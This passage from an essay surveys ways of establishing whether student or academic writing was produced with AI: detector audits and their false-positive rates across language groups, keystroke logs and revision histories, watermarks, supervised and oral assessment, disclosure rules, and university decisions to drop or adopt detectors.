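A school that keeps a detector can measure how often it wrongly flags the school's own students. The school can run the detector on essays written before ChatGPT's release, using the threshold it plans to adopt, and count the flags for each first-language group. If the count exceeds the limit in its policy, the school can raise the threshold or drop the detector.

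*Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* describes a small check of this kind. Pangram rated all 278 pre-ChatGPT reading responses from Reagle's course as human, so the false-positive rate for such texts is probably below about 1%. That limit would be somewhat higher if the same students wrote many of the responses. It would also be much higher for a minority of the class. If 30 of the responses came from non-native writers, the rate for that group could still be almost 10%. To rule out a rate above 1%, a school needs about 300 essays from each group without a single flag.

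The sample should also match the assignment. The University of Kentucky warns that false positives are more likely in genres with fixed phrasing, such as descriptions of methods. Few schools have enough old lab reports by non-native writers to check this themselves, which is a good reason for vendors to train on such texts and publish error rates by group. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* reports that Jabarian and Imas, who proposed the policy cap, also want regular audits with published results.

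New models are one reason to repeat the audits. Hao collected 400 essays from each of seven OpenAI models, on two GRE questions, and trained a separate detector for each model. The detectors used only perplexity, measured with GPT-2. Those trained on one of the five older models mostly detected essays from the other four, with AUCs above 0.8, but did poorly on essays from GPT-5 and o4-mini. A detector trained on all seven models did very well on each of them. The main risk from a new model is more false negatives, since the same detector at the same threshold will classify the same human essays as it did before.

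Hao works at ETS and writes about standardised tests, where examiners supervise the writing, the questions are fixed and thousands of genuine answers exist to train a detector. Because the questions are fixed, examiners can also use a method that depends less on style: they generate perhaps 200 machine-written essays per question and look for substantial overlap with a submission. As with plagiarism, a person can inspect the match, although stock phrases may overlap by chance.

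Hao opposes banning detectors and compares them to cars, which societies regulate rather than ban, despite accidents. That argument applies better to testing organisations like ETS than to teachers using an off-the-shelf product.

### Evidence from the writing process

Notes, drafts and revision histories show how a text was written, so they are evidence of authorship whether the final prose is plain or polished. A committee report on AI in teaching (MIT, 2026) suggests that instructors can have students submit a document's version history with their work. If the history shows that a student finished in a few minutes what normally takes hours, the instructor can ask about that. *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible* (Gortmaker, 2026) also treats such a record as the start of a conversation.

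Keystroke logs are more detailed, recording when a writer presses and releases each key. According to the research Hao reviews, people pause, type in bursts and backtrack when composing, and do much less of this when copying. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) recorded students answering questions first alone and then with ChatGPT. Its classifiers reached F1 scores above 97% in structured settings, and 86.9% when students paraphrased ChatGPT's answers as they typed. For writers and texts outside the training data, F1 ranged from 64% to 96%.

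Results from a real exam are less impressive. *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the Duolingo English Test, which people take remotely with pasting disabled. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest test takers, the system caught 41% of those who had copied text from elsewhere.

The system's false positive rate was 2.8% in Eastern Asia, 1.5% in Southern Asia and 0.2% in Northern America. An honest test taker in Eastern Asia was about 12 times as likely to be flagged as one in Northern America, though Niu and colleagues call these differences small. First language alone can't explain the gap, because the rates for Latin America and South-eastern Asia were only about 0.3%. Some of the flags may also have been correct, if the proctors had missed copying. Still, a keystroke classifier can penalise an unusual way of typing, much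 as a text detector penalises an unusual way of writing. Duolingo has a person confirm the finding before it acts against anyone.

Process evidence also burdens people who draft elsewhere. In one data set that Mehta and colleagues used, participants wrote a text and later retyped it, and the retyped version served as an example of assisted writing. A student who drafts on paper, or in Mandarin, and types up a clean English version could produce a similar log. That student would have to keep the earlier draft, and the university would have to find someone who can read it.

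Comparing a suspicious log with the student's earlier ones is not very reliable either. Babalola, Buddarapu and colleagues, in *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features*, analysed 8,576 writing sessions by American pupils in grades 7 and 8. For each feature of the logs, they calculated how much of the variation came from lasting differences between pupils:

stability = variance between pupils ÷ (variance between pupils + variance within each pupil's sessions)

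A value near 1 means that a pupil writes in much the same way every time. Most features had low values, so the same pupil's writing process varied greatly from task to task. Only a few word-level timing measures were moderately stable. Adults may be more consistent.

Typing rhythm can also identify people, which makes the logs a privacy risk. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which 100 keystrokes were enough to pick out one person among 1,000. A revision history reveals less, and a school could let students keep their own and decide whether to share it. A detailed history strongly supports a writer's account, but people also draft on paper and lose files, so not having one proves little.

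### Watermarks

A watermark doesn't depend on the writer's style. In the common method that Hao describes, the software makes the model favour a designated subset of tokens as it generates text. Suppose a secret key picks a new half of the vocabulary at each position. In 200 tokens, a person who doesn't know the key will use the favoured half about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 7, whether their vocabulary is simple or elaborate. A text with 140 such tokens almost certainly came from the watermarked model. A text without a watermark may still be machine-written, because many models don't add one and later editing can weaken the signal.

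Google reported in 2024 that it had added a text watermark to its Gemini chatbot. Hao, writing in February 2026, considers broad adoption unlikely, partly because nobody can add a watermark to open models already in circulation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, with an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing. The exception matters to non-native writers because a watermark shows that a model chose the words, even if it did so while correcting someone's own draft.

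### Supervised writing and oral questions

If an invigilator watches a student write an essay, the school doesn't need to judge from its style who wrote it. But MIT warns that class time limits how much thought students can put into their writing, and Gortmaker thinks this drawback is especially serious for advanced college writing. Time pressure is also usually harder on people writing in a second language. Extra time, a dictionary and less emphasis on grammar in grading would help them. Hao suggests reconsidering the weight given to grammar now that software can correct it.

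Hao also recommends combining take-home assignments with supervised writing, so instructors can check whether the two are consistent. This is risky for non-native writers, who will write better English at home, with a week and a dictionary, than in a 50-minute class. A teacher who takes the difference as a sign of cheating is again judging authorship by style. It would be safer to compare the ideas in the two pieces.

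In an oral follow-up, the teacher asks about the work, such as why the student chose a source or what would change the conclusion. This tests understanding, which is only indirect evidence of authorship. A student can study a machine-written essay beforehand, and an honest student can freeze. Many people also write a second language better than they speak it, so the teacher should allow pauses and notes, and ignore accent and grammar. Careless questioning can harm students, as in the OIA case where a student's remark about looking up synonyms was treated as an "admission".

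If schools ask only flagged students to explain their work, writing style still determines who comes under suspicion. Questioning everyone avoids this, but at 15 minutes each, 200 students would take 50 hours. Choosing a tenth of the students at random also avoids it and would take five hours.

Many courses would struggle to make such changes. Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* reports that the think tank Policy Exchange sent information requests to 120 British universities in 2024 and found that 78% relied on remote online exams for marks that count. A staff member at Washington State University objected that some programmes can't rely less on writing or add in-person assessments, according to the university's Faculty Senate in *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026).

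### Disclosure and language editing

Disclosure rules concern what a tool did to a text, and the finished style seldom shows this. Suppose a researcher writes "The patients which received the drug was recovering more fast", and a model changes this to "Patients who received the drug recovered faster". The model has edited only the language, because the claim is the same. If it adds "probably because it reduces inflammation", it has supplied content. Springer Nature's journal policy exempts AI-assisted copy editing of an author's own text from declaration, but not content that a model creates.

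A detector can't apply such a rule. Karr and colleagues note that a lightly edited abstract can count as either AI text or assisted human writing, so a flag that is correct under one institution's rules may be a false alarm under another's.

*What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that universities haven't agreed on which uses of AI are acceptable. In August 2026, a student newspaper at Berkeley used Pangram to check an opinion piece by the mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova, and Pangram rated it 33% AI-generated. She said she had used AI only to help edit it. The percentage can't show whether that is true or whether such editing was acceptable.

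The preprint platform SSRN had firmer grounds when it removed articles by the Chicago statistician Nicholas Polson in September, because he had admitted using a language model on hundreds of papers without clearly disclosing it. In October, Dartmouth's provost resigned after a detector flagged some of his published writing and he acknowledged using a model, though he maintained that it had not replaced his own research or judgement.

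Palmer writes that the lack of consensus discourages academics from disclosing AI use. As long as disclosure can damage a writer's reputation, requiring it puts non-native writers at greater risk because they need help more often than fluent colleagues do. Journals could reduce this risk by exempting language editing, or by withholding the disclosure statement from reviewers until they have judged the paper.

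Students also face rules that change from course to course. *New research reveals the variability of policies, practices and student experience* (2026), from QAA, the British agency for quality in higher education, found that inconsistencies between and within institutions confuse staff and students. MIT's committee offers instructors sample policies that range from unrestricted use to a complete ban, including one that allows AI only as a support tool. It wants every course to post a policy and give the reasons for it, but MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) leaves this voluntary for the autumn.

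### What universities have decided

Several universities have switched off AI detectors because of errors or unfairness. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) announced that the university would stop using AI detection in September 2025, citing unreliability, bias against students whose first language is not English, and cost. In the university's own tests, Turnitin had rated human text as 100% AI-generated more than once. Waterloo also stated that no product could effectively identify AI text, but the 2026 tests of Pangram contradict this, at least for fully machine-written essays.

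The University of Cape Town stopped using AI detection tools on 1 October 2025, under a framework that favours AI literacy and better assessment over surveillance (Nozulela, 2025, *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin’s AI Score*). The University of the Free State, also in South Africa, followed on 1 July 2026 because of concerns about accuracy, fairness and due process (Nova News, *UFS to stop AI detection software across all faculties*).

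Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detection in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026) reports that a third of the university's hearing-board cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended with the student found "not responsible" because the accuser had offered only a detector's result. That same month, a Boise State University committee advised against adopting detectors or using their output as evidence of misconduct (*AI Detection Tools in Higher Education*, 2026).

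Other departures from Turnitin are weak evidence about how well its detector works. According to Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026), the service was suspended in June because of new contract terms. Southampton will leave after the 2026–27 academic year because of proposed terms that would have let Turnitin train AI on students' work. Turnitin denies the accusations, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026). University College London was reviewing its use of Turnitin in November, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) lists budget, privacy and equity as reasons, along with doubts about the tool's effectiveness.

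Meanwhile, other institutions are adding detectors. *AI Detectors in College Classrooms* (Sharkey, 2026), an instructor's personal account from October, describes colleges increasingly connecting Turnitin and Pangram to Canvas, the software students use to submit assignments. Pangram can then scan every submission automatically, so at least all students get the same check.

Teachers without a detector can still mistake a student's style for evidence of AI use. FE Week reports that a study for NCFE, a British awarding body, found that supposed signs of AI, such as superficial answers, are also common in weaker students' work. Davis cites research in which even people experienced at spotting AI text wrongly flagged 4% or more of human writing. Washington State therefore requires more than an instructor's suspicion to find misconduct, and it does not allow a case to rest on a detector alone.
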